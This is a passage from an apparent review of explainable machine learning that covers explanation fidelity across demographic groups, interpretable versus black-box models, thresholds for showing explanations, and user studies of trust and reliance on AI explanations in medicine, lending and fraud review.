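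Another approach trains the model to use, or appear to use, the evidence that people consider relevant. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on images of clothes placed over photographs. They added shortcuts that predicted the type of clothing: a coloured square, a matching background or a tint over the whole image. Then they compared several training methods on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and explained the results in six ways.

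Training on images with everything but the clothing removed gave the best accuracy once the shortcuts stopped working, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. Training the network so that its heatmaps fell on the clothing improved plausibility the most, raising the share of the heatmap's total on the clothing by up to 14 points. Neither method reliably improved fidelity, which Dembinsky and colleagues measured by altering the highest-scoring parts of the image first. The changes varied with the network, the explanation method and the shortcut.

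In one case with a strong background shortcut, training the convolutional network on clothing alone made it more accurate and less reliant on the background, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. A network that relies on a coloured square can be easy to explain faithfully because one small region determines its answer, and training it to use the clothing instead may make it harder to explain. The experiment used artificial images and did not include groups of people, so it cannot show what would happen to gaps between patient groups in a hospital.

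*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) does compare groups. It trains a language model to hide demographic information and match human explanations, and reports smaller gaps in plausibility between groups as a result. The results of Dembinsky and colleagues give good reason not to assume that gaps in fidelity shrank too.

### Equal fidelity or the best result for the worst-served group

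Suppose a lender is choosing between three explanation methods for two groups of equal size.

| Method | Fidelity for group A | Fidelity for group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 96% | 91% | 93.5% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |

Method 1 has the smallest fidelity gap between the groups, method 3 has the highest average fidelity, and method 2 has the highest fidelity for the worst-served group. The main argument for choosing by the worst-served group is that both groups get more faithful explanations from method 2 than from method 1.

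The case for giving groups equally good explanations is stronger when people compete for something. If a law school has a fixed number of places and better explanations help applicants correct mistakes, group B could lose places because of group A's advantage under method 2, even though group B's explanations have improved. Applicants do not compete in this way when a lender approves everyone below a fixed risk level.

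The worst-group rule can also select a method by chance, because the worst-served group is often small. A lender could reduce this risk by combining several months of applications before choosing, or by comparing the lower ends of the confidence intervals.

Balagopalan and colleagues used the worst-group rule to choose the settings in both of their retraining experiments. Under that rule, a setting that raised every group's fidelity equally would have counted as an improvement, even though it left the gap unchanged. Some of the remaining gaps might therefore have been smaller if the researchers had aimed to minimise them, perhaps at the expense of overall fidelity.

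### How strong the case is against a single fix

Balagopalan and colleagues say only that a single solution "might not exist across all settings", but their experiments show that none of the remedies they tried worked everywhere. Rebalancing failed most clearly, because it widened a gap. Retraining LIME left gaps even where it helped.

But they tested few remedies, each on a narrow range of cases. They retrained only LIME, rebalanced only trees, and tested the fairer networks on two datasets with global surrogates. They did not combine remedies, for example by switching to an additive surrogate and then retraining it on its errors. No theorem in this literature rules out a method that gives short explanations with equally high fidelity for every group.

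Some newer methods could come close on particular measures. A developer could calibrate a conformal explainer separately for each group, so that explanations for every group reach the same fidelity. This would probably make explanations longer for the group that is harder to explain, replacing a gap in fidelity with a gap in readability. Nobody in the studies above tried this, and until someone does, a lender or hospital has to measure the gaps again after applying any remedy, using its own model and more than one measure.

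## Deciding whether an explanation is good enough to show

A hospital or lender that still finds a gap after trying the available remedies has five options:

1. Show the explanation and disclose how it falls short.
2. Withhold it for the groups or cases where it tests badly.
3. Give it only to technical staff, who use it to look for faults in the model.
4. Replace the black box with a model that people can read directly.
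5. Give no explanation and report how well the model performed in tests.

A hospital can choose any of these, but a US lender must give reasons to people it refuses. If its explanations do too poorly in tests to use, it needs a better explanation method or a different model.

Showing explanations only to technical staff makes sense when a method gives useful hints but not reliable conclusions. A developer who sees a heatmap highlight a printed marker can remove the marker and rerun the model, so a false lead wastes little time. Günther and colleagues are more concerned about high-risk uses, where readers expect to draw safe conclusions. A doctor might mistake SHAP scores for a guide to how treating the highlighted feature would affect the patient.

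### The argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. If explanations are wrong for 10% of people and nobody knows which 10%, a reader cannot trust any one of them, or the black box. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, because these come with exact explanations.

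Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may use only features that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, the linear model included a feature that COMPAS does not use.

The readable alternative in this case has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs over 130 inputs. If 1% of those inputs had typing errors, about 73% of people would have at least one on their form.

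Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies that sell black-box models to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

The argument is strongest against global surrogates, which are supposed to represent the whole model. A narrower explanation can be incomplete without being false. "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but a lender can check whether it is true by querying the model once. Rudin objects that what counts as the smallest change may differ from person to person, which makes such statements less useful but doesn't make them false. A lender can also find many of the 10% of explanations that are wrong by comparing the surrogate's output with the model's for each applicant. This check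 would miss an explanation that cites the wrong feature but gets the right output.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that an approximate explanation of a black box could be good enough for a stated purpose, just as the ideal gas law helps people understand how gases behave even though it is not strictly true of any real gas. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of validated scientific models. Engineers know roughly at what pressures the gas law becomes inaccurate, but few explanations come with similar information about where they fail.

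### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, and those corrections improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did.

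*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026), the most recent large comparison, reports mixed results across four collections of classification datasets. TabICLv2 is a large network trained in advance to handle tables, and CatBoost combines many decision trees. The last two columns show results for two readable models, an additive model and the one the paper introduces.

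| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Additive model | New readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 83.3% |

The additive model is within a point of CatBoost on three of the collections, so Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the kind of black box that was common in 2018. The additive model trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. The new readable model trails it by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, but relies on TabICLv2 to get that close.

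These tests used at most 1,600 training cases per dataset, so the gap could be different for a lender with hundreds of thousands. In the FinRegLab credit study, the complex models' AUROCs were about 5 points higher, although the simpler models also had far fewer features.

A small loss of accuracy can matter a lot. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, predicted whether a patient on the waiting list would accept a donated kidney within the first 100 offers. A single decision tree was right for 78.8% of kidneys and XGBoost for 81.5%, so the tree made about 580 more mistakes across the 21,574 test kidneys.

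The evidence for images is thinner. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical models that compare a scan with learned examples, reports that several match black-box models on their own benchmarks but are more complex to build and train. Most of the classification studies it covers offer explanations based on parts of the image or on similar cases, but none of the 27 studies of outlining organs or tumours do. Grote argues that full readability may not be feasible in medicine, but that a moderate version serves clinical purposes considerably better.

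*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so developers cannot assume that one method will do well everywhere. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) sensibly recommends a complex model only if its extra performance is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Applying this rule means trying several readable models first, as Rudin's weaker proposal would also force companies to do.

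### How people can misread a readable model

The new model in the table shows how an exact explanation can mislead. For each person, TabICLv2 selects similar past cases, and the software fits a linear formula to TabICLv2's outputs. The formula then makes the prediction, so its coefficients describe that step exactly. But a feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect which past cases TabICLv2 selects. So an applicant told that income had no effect might find that a different income changed the result.

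In an additive model, a person's score for debt is exact, but it doesn't show whether the model's curve for debt rises or falls on either side of that person's debt. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP scores from additive models are uninformative, by their strict definition, if nothing limits how jagged the curves are. The reader needs to see the curves, which a short list of reasons leaves out.

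Some image models first score concepts that a doctor would recognise, such as an irregular border, and then use those scores to make a diagnosis. According to *DDxBasis* (2026), these scores can leak information about the diagnosis. A score of 0.7 for "irregular border" may therefore partly reflect something in the image unrelated to the border.

A readable model can also be wrong about the world. Eisenberg and colleagues created four artificial tasks in which they knew which features determined each label, and scored how well each method found those features on a scale from 0 to 1. Their readable model averaged 0.54 and the additive model 0.46. LIME explanations of TabICLv2 averaged 0.71, helped by a score of 0.96 on one task. Someone who wants to learn what causes a disease could therefore learn more from an imperfect explanation of a good model, but a readable model is still better for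 someone contesting a decision.

### Relying on validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, reject the idea that clinicians need an explanation of each prediction. According to Holm, they think clinicians should rely on a black box once researchers have validated it thoroughly in many different populations and shown that patients do better and that the system does not disproportionately affect marginalised groups. Doctors already use drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because randomised trials have shown that they work. The three researchers accept that explanations help developers, but not that explanations justify acting on an individual prediction.

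One reason for this view is that heatmaps show which parts of an image a model used but not what it detected there, so clinicians tend to assume that it detected what they see. Rudin makes a similar point with a photograph of a dog whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that people also find it hard not to read explanations as causal, and may wrongly dismiss a good model when its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge.

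Holm replies that validation is not enough when clinician and patient are supposed to decide together. Suppose a validated black box recommends a double mastectomy. The clinician can tell the patient that the system is usually right, but not why it ranked this treatment above the others, and the patient may need to know why to give informed consent. Holm accepts that validation alone may be enough for some other decisions.

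The example supports explaining the model's ranking less than it seems to. The patient mainly wants to know why surgery would help, which is a medical question, but even a perfectly faithful explanation shows only which inputs led the model to rank surgery first. That can still be useful, for instance if the ranking depends on a test result that the laboratory has since corrected.

In practice, hospitals often lack the validation that would replace explanations. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals test the model on data from elsewhere. Even a good result from another hospital may not hold at a new site, and *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) calls for each site to test the model repeatedly on its own patients. A hospital that gives up on explanations would have to do this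 testing and report the results by group, since average accuracy, like average fidelity, can hide poor results for some groups.

### Setting a pass mark

Lago and colleagues set no pass mark in their framework for medical devices, and say that developers must define and justify thresholds for each application. A universal pass mark would make little sense, because a score of 0.9 means different things on different measures. For example, a surrogate that approves every loan applicant can score above 0.9 on agreement with the original model if that model approves more than 90% of applicants. The harm from a wrong explanation also varies. A wrong reason for a film recommendation hardly matters, but a wrong reason for refusing a loan could lead the applicant to spend a year paying off the wrong debt.

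Another way to set a pass mark is to weigh the harm of a wrong explanation against the benefit of a right one. Pollack and colleagues did something similar for kidney predictions. When a kidney looks hard to place, staff can offer it out of turn, which is unfair to the patients they skip but may save the kidney. The researchers treated an unnecessary skip as half as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal queue, so they calculated that staff should consider skipping the queue when the chance of an early acceptance is below two thirds. Their readable rules settled a case only if the whole 99% confidence interval was on one side of that threshold. The rules settled 93.5% of cases, and the rest went for further review.

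The same reasoning works for explanations. Let $q$ be the chance that an explanation is right, $B$ the benefit of showing a right one and $H$ the harm of showing a wrong one, both compared with showing nothing. Showing it is worthwhile if

$$qB>(1-q)H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

If a wrong explanation does as much harm as a right one does good, an explanation should be at least 50% likely to be right before it is shown. If a wrong one does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%, and at nineteen times it is 95%.

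The formula needs a definition of "right" that suits the use. A lender might count a notice as right if correcting the first feature it lists would lower the predicted risk by at least 2 points. An R-squared or deletion score cannot go into the formula directly, because it is not a share of correct explanations. The harm is harder to estimate because it depends on what readers do with a wrong explanation, but a hospital can try a range of values and see whether its decision changes. Research cited by Günther and colleagues shows that providers can manipulate explanations to make a model look better than it is, so someone other than the provider should run the tests.

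### When the average passes and a group fails

Suppose a hospital's model predicts kidney failure, and an explanation names one main reason for each warning. The hospital judges that a wrong reason does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so it needs 90% of the explanations to be right. It checks 1,000 of them by querying the model directly. In the last column, each right explanation counts as +1 and each wrong one as −9.

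| Patients | Explanations tested | Right | Share right | Net benefit of showing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 900 | 846 | 94% | +360 |
| 75 and over | 100 | 78 | 78% | −120 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 924 | 92.4% | +240 |

The explanations pass on average, but those for older patients do more harm than good. Withholding them would raise the total from 240 to 360. The failure is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for older patients runs from about 69% to 85%. If the hospital had tested explanations for only 20 older patients and found 16 right, the interval would run from 58% to 92%. The cautious choice would then be to withhold the explanations until more tests were available.

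The hospital could also withhold explanations case by case, without using age. With LIME, it could compare the surrogate's output with the model's for each patient and hide the explanation if they differed by more than a set amount. This check would not work for SHAP, because its scores always add up to the model's output.

Withholding explanations for older patients leaves their clinicians with none, so the hospital should look for another method first. Suppose a second method is right for 91% of patients in both groups. It passes for both, but using it for everyone lowers the net benefit to 100 because it makes more mistakes for younger patients than the original method does. Keeping the original method for patients under 75 and using the second for older patients gives a net benefit of 370. Every patient then gets an explanation that passes, and the hospital still has a gap of 3 points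 to disclose.

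## What users do with imperfect explanations and with warnings about them

Disclosing a gap is useful only if users then rely less on wrong explanations and keep using the right ones. When Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer, they had to assume how people respond to poor explanations. Other researchers have run experiments with clinicians, law students, fraud analysts and members of the public.

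### When an explanation reveals a bad model

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to read about patients with acute respiratory failure, look at their chest X-rays, and judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions, according to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

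| What the clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% baseline accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models' heatmaps pointed to irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the fault obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. But the heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a little but fell well short of reversing the loss. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the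 patient did not have.

Low fidelity can't explain this result, because the heatmaps showed what was wrong with the models. The students who saw LIME explanations of the wolf classifier did notice its fault, perhaps because snow is easier to recognise as irrelevant than a patch of bone on an X-ray.

### When a high-fidelity explanation hides one

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that they expected people to distrust. They first asked 47 law students which features such a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The finished model used race and gender but not jail terms or failures to appear.

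Lakkaraju and Bastani then wrote three explanations of the model as sets of if-then rules. They showed each of 41 students either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | 98.9% | 10% |
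| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only jail terms and failures to appear | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per group, 9.1% is probably one person, so the paper's estimate that the last explanation raised trust by a factor of 9.8 is very imprecise. But a difference between roughly one in ten and nine in ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

A misleading explanation can reach such high fidelity because other features reveal race. Call a model or explanation acceptable if it uses the features people want and avoids the ones they object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that the best acceptable explanation disagrees with the real model in at most this share of cases:

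$$L+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

Here $L$ is the error of the best explanation that may use any feature, and $\epsilon_R$ is how often the best acceptable model disagrees with the real one. $\epsilon_A$ is the extra error from requiring an explanation of that acceptable model to be acceptable too. If $L$ and $\epsilon_R$ are both 1% and $\epsilon_A$ is 0.5%, a misleading explanation with at least 96.5% fidelity must exist.

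The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The warning did not protect them, but every group received it, so trust might have been even higher without it. The paper's description also suggests that the students saw each explanation's fidelity score. If so, an accurate score of 98.2% may have reassured them.

Six other students could ask for rules showing how the model treated people of different races and genders, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result supports the advice to ask the model specific questions.

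### Whether people notice low fidelity

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a classifier's help. The study had 286 valid responses. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group.

Some participants saw the four words that mattered most to the classifier (the faithful words), some saw four random words, and the rest saw no explanation. The classifiers kept their original prediction at least 97% of the time when given only the faithful words, and 72% to 77% of the time when given only the random words. The table shows average trust scores from a questionnaire.

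| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanation did. Explanations made of random words lowered trust more than faithful ones only when the classifier was 76% accurate. When it was 97% accurate, both kinds of explanation lowered trust.

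Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often people abandoned a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% accurate classifier, people did this in 36% of the possible cases with faithful words, 17% with random words and 6% with no explanation. These figures are noisy because such an accurate classifier makes only about one mistake in 15 tweets, but the difference between 36% and 6% was statistically significant. The faithful explanation made people report less trust but follow more of the classifier's mistakes, so a hospital or lender shouldn't rely on a trust questionnaire to tell whether its explanations are safe.

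The random words were implausible as well as unfaithful, so people may have reacted only to their implausibility. Papenmeier and colleagues did not test explanations that were plausible but unfaithful.

### Professional fraud analysts

Most experiments use simplified tasks or people without professional experience. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on three professional analysts who check an online retailer's transactions for fraud. The same analysts had taken part in a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues, who concluded that explanations improved the analysts' accuracy.

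The new experiment was closer to the analysts' normal work. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, which matches the real rate, while the earlier study had raised it to 50%. Analysts could approve or decline a transaction, or pass a suspicious one to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 transactions under each condition, up from 200 or 300. The researchers also added two conditions with useless explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

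Accuracy treats every mistake as equally costly, so Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the revenue that mistakes lost as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With $v_i$ as a transaction's value, their assumptions give

$$\text{loss}=\frac{0.8\sum_{\text{declined, legitimate}}v_i+3\sum_{\text{approved, fraudulent}}v_i}{4\sum_{\text{legitimate}}v_i}$$

Wrongly declining a $100 purchase therefore costs $80, since the customer may pay another way or never come back. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. The 4 in the denominator represents the sale and the customer's expected future purchases.

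| Information shown | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Details and the model's fraud score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter (a method for tree models) | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
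| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The fraud score made the analysts faster. None of the explanations significantly improved their decisions, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them down by about 15 seconds. With LIME, the analysts had the highest accuracy but also lost the most revenue. Those differences could be due to chance, but they show how measuring only accuracy could lead researchers to recommend the wrong tool.

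The analysts felt less confident with useless explanations than with real ones and rated the information as much worse, but their decisions were about as good either way. The real explanations also made them about 10 percentage points more likely to say they were sure, without making them right more often.

With three analysts and about 75 frauds per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The analysts also saw SHAP first and the useless explanations last, so they had time to learn to ignore explanations. Since several parts of the design changed at once, it's impossible to say which change removed the benefit found in 2021. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues did not report the explanations' fidelity, the results don't show whether more faithful ones would have helped.

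### Showing people how faithful an explanation is

A developer could display a fidelity score beside each explanation. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tried this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* Their score is the share of altered copies of an image on which the explanation and the model give the same or similar output.

Participants saw images of chest X-rays and butterflies. On each image, the researchers had drawn a heatmap that highlighted either the relevant place or an irrelevant one. Each image also came with a fidelity score that was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). Participants rated whether they would recommend the model on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). They knew that every model was 97% accurate.

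The doctors were the experts on X-rays, so the researchers made the students the experts on butterflies by teaching only them to tell males from females. The table shows how much average trust rose when one part of the explanation improved.

| Who judged what | Heatmap in the right place, high score | Heatmap in the right place, low score | High score, heatmap in the right place | High score, heatmap in the wrong place |
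|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students, butterflies (taught) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, butterflies (not taught) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The first two columns of numbers show the effect of moving the heatmap from the wrong place to the right one, and the last two show the effect of raising the fidelity score.

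Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on fidelity and experts base theirs on whether the heatmap agrees with what they know. The evidence about experts is strong, and one doctor wrote that the heatmap was "more important than any F value stats". The evidence about laypeople is much weaker, since only one of their four comparisons for fidelity, the 0.80, was statistically significant. (The paper gives the cut-off for significance as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by its 36 tests is 0.0014, which is the value its results follow.)

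The doctors also responded to the score. When the heatmap was in the right place on an X-ray, a high score raised their trust by 0.82, more than it raised the students' trust. Averaged over both heatmap positions, the score changed the doctors' trust by about 0.5 on X-rays and 0.6 on butterflies. Expertise mainly added a strong reaction to the heatmap's position.

Someone who fully understood the score would ignore the position of a heatmap with a fidelity of 0.05, because that heatmap gives almost no information about the model. On X-rays, the position still changed the doctors' trust by 1.11 points, compared with 1.81 at high fidelity, which suggests that the low score removed about 40% of the heatmap's influence. Han and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and real scores are rarely so extreme. A clinician might respond much less to the difference between 0.82 and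 0.91.

A warning in words might be easier to understand than a number. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning on 418 UK adults who judged an AI system for detecting skin cancer. For each of 15 images, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a heatmap. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

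One group saw no example predictions before starting. Three other groups each saw two examples: both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening an image can greatly change the prediction and the explanation, even though the lesion is the same.

Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six benchmarks of the system's performance. The group that received the warning differed significantly from the group with no examples on three benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. But the warned group had also seen examples, so the warning may not explain the difference. The better comparison is with the group that saw one example of each kind without the warning, and the researchers found no significant difference between that group and the warned group. The study is therefore weak evidence that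 the warning itself helped.

They also conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched the benchmarks, compared with 3% for the introduction. Much of this difference could come from the measure itself, because most of the benchmarks depend on the set of cases. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, those who saw a set with 70% accuracy would look better calibrated than those who saw one with 50% accuracy. In the raw trust ratings, the two explained similar shares of the variation, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

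None of these experiments measured whether disclosing an explanation's weaknesses helped people make better decisions about individual cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked about deploying a model, Han and colleagues asked about recommending one, and Ventura and colleagues collected ratings.

### Disclosing the model's reliability

Much of the advice on disclosure comes from experiments in which participants learned how reliable the model was, not how faithful its explanations were. The only disclosure in this section with good evidence of improving decisions is also about the model's reliability.

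In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad and colleagues (2025) had 272 participants each make 40 predictions about income, with a bonus that depended on how many were correct. One of the five groups had no AI, and another saw only the AI's predictions. Each of the other three saw the predictions along with a statement that the AI was 80% accurate, its confidence in each prediction, or its record on similar people. To produce that record, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree on the main model's mistakes to recognise the kinds of cases the model tended to get wrong.

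*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that users made better decisions when they saw the AI's record on similar cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. The record was especially useful when the AI was confident but wrong.

An overall accuracy figure doesn't help users decide which predictions to question. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time on two thirds of cases and 50% of the time on the rest is 80% accurate overall. Users would know when to be careful if they were told which cases the model gets right only half the time.

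Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better. Gurney and colleagues use the results to advise on tools for physicians, but their participants predicted incomes, so the benefit might not carry over to a busy hospital ward.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* reports another experiment, on how laypeople's trust depends on a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they see in practice. Ventura and colleagues summarise earlier research as suggesting that observed accuracy often matters more. This is a problem for disclosing fidelity, because people can often find out later whether a prediction was right but rarely whether an explanation was faithful.

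A developer could adapt Behzad and colleagues' method to explanations by training a tree on the cases where an explanation fails a direct test, then showing readers how often explanations of similar cases were right. This seems more promising than reporting an average fidelity score, but none of these experiments tried it.

### Written explanations from language models

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three experiments with university students, who earned money for each correct answer. In the first, 27 students solved visual pattern puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation, either a heatmap or text from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, changed little after the answer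 (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

The second experiment put 100 students into five groups of 20. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. They recorded how often students agreed with its right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with correct ones. Students who saw text explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%. However, the overall comparison of correction rates across the AI-assisted groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The groups' total accuracy did not differ significantly either.

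According to *When AI Should Not Explain Itself*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), an earlier version of the paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox* and presented fluent explanations as a cause of excessive reliance. The revised conclusion, that the best form of help depends on the task, fits the data better.

The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with 80 students in four groups. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

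| Help with the LSAT questions | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

This time the language model's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. The gain from corrections is less certain, because the paper reports the same test result for corrections and for total accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Even with the best kind of help, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

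Earlier LSAT results were less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explanations made people rely more on the AI even when it was wrong. According to a reanalysis of that study's LSAT data, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

Some of these differences may arise because readers can check some explanations more easily than others. Someone reading an argument about an LSAT question can compare it with the passage, while someone reading a description of a visual puzzle has to translate it back into shapes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports this idea with experiments in which people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in some situations, and the paper argues that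 people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. Cohen and colleagues caution that their own experiments also differed in the models used and the quality of the explanations.

The LSAT explanations could help without being faithful, because a sound argument can lead a reader to the right answer even if the model reached it another way. That is enough for someone who wants to solve the problem, but a refused applicant needs to know how the model reached its decision.

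### What a warning can cost

A general warning could make people ignore good explanations as well as bad ones. As in the previous section, let $q$ be the chance that an explanation is right, $B$ the benefit of a right one and $H$ the harm of a wrong one. Suppose that after reading the warning, people act on only a share $s$ of the explanations and cannot tell which are right. The average net benefit is then

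$$s\,[\,qB-(1-q)H\,]$$

If the bracketed term is positive, the warning reduces the benefit. If it is negative, the warning reduces the harm, but withholding the explanations would eliminate it. In the kidney-failure example, a warning that halved the use of all the original explanations would cut their total net benefit from 240 to 120. A warning is therefore worth having only if it makes people more sceptical of wrong explanations than of right ones.

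People may also stop reading a warning that appears every time (warning fatigue). In the same example, 76 of 1,000 explanations were wrong, so more than nine in ten warnings would accompany a correct explanation. Suppose the hospital instead flagged only explanations that failed an automatic check, and the check caught 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flagged 5% of the right ones. About 61 of the 107 flags would then be on wrong explanations, so staff would have much more reason to take the flags seriously.

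These experiments were too short to measure warning fatigue. Ventura and colleagues gave their warning once, before 15 cases, and Han and colleagues showed each person 12 images. The closest evidence is from Amarasinghe and colleagues, who suspect that their fraud analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations as the experiment went on. Staff could learn to ignore warnings in the same way. A hospital or lender could check for this by tracking how often staff act on flagged explanations over several months.

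## Writing the disclosure for clinicians

A clinician may have only a minute or two for a scan, so an on-screen disclosure has to fit into a few sentences. A developer needs a much longer record of what the explanation is for and how it performed in tests to write those sentences. Lago and colleagues, the FDA scientists who ran the mammogram experiment, propose a standard form for that record, called an explainability card.

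### The FDA scientists' reporting card

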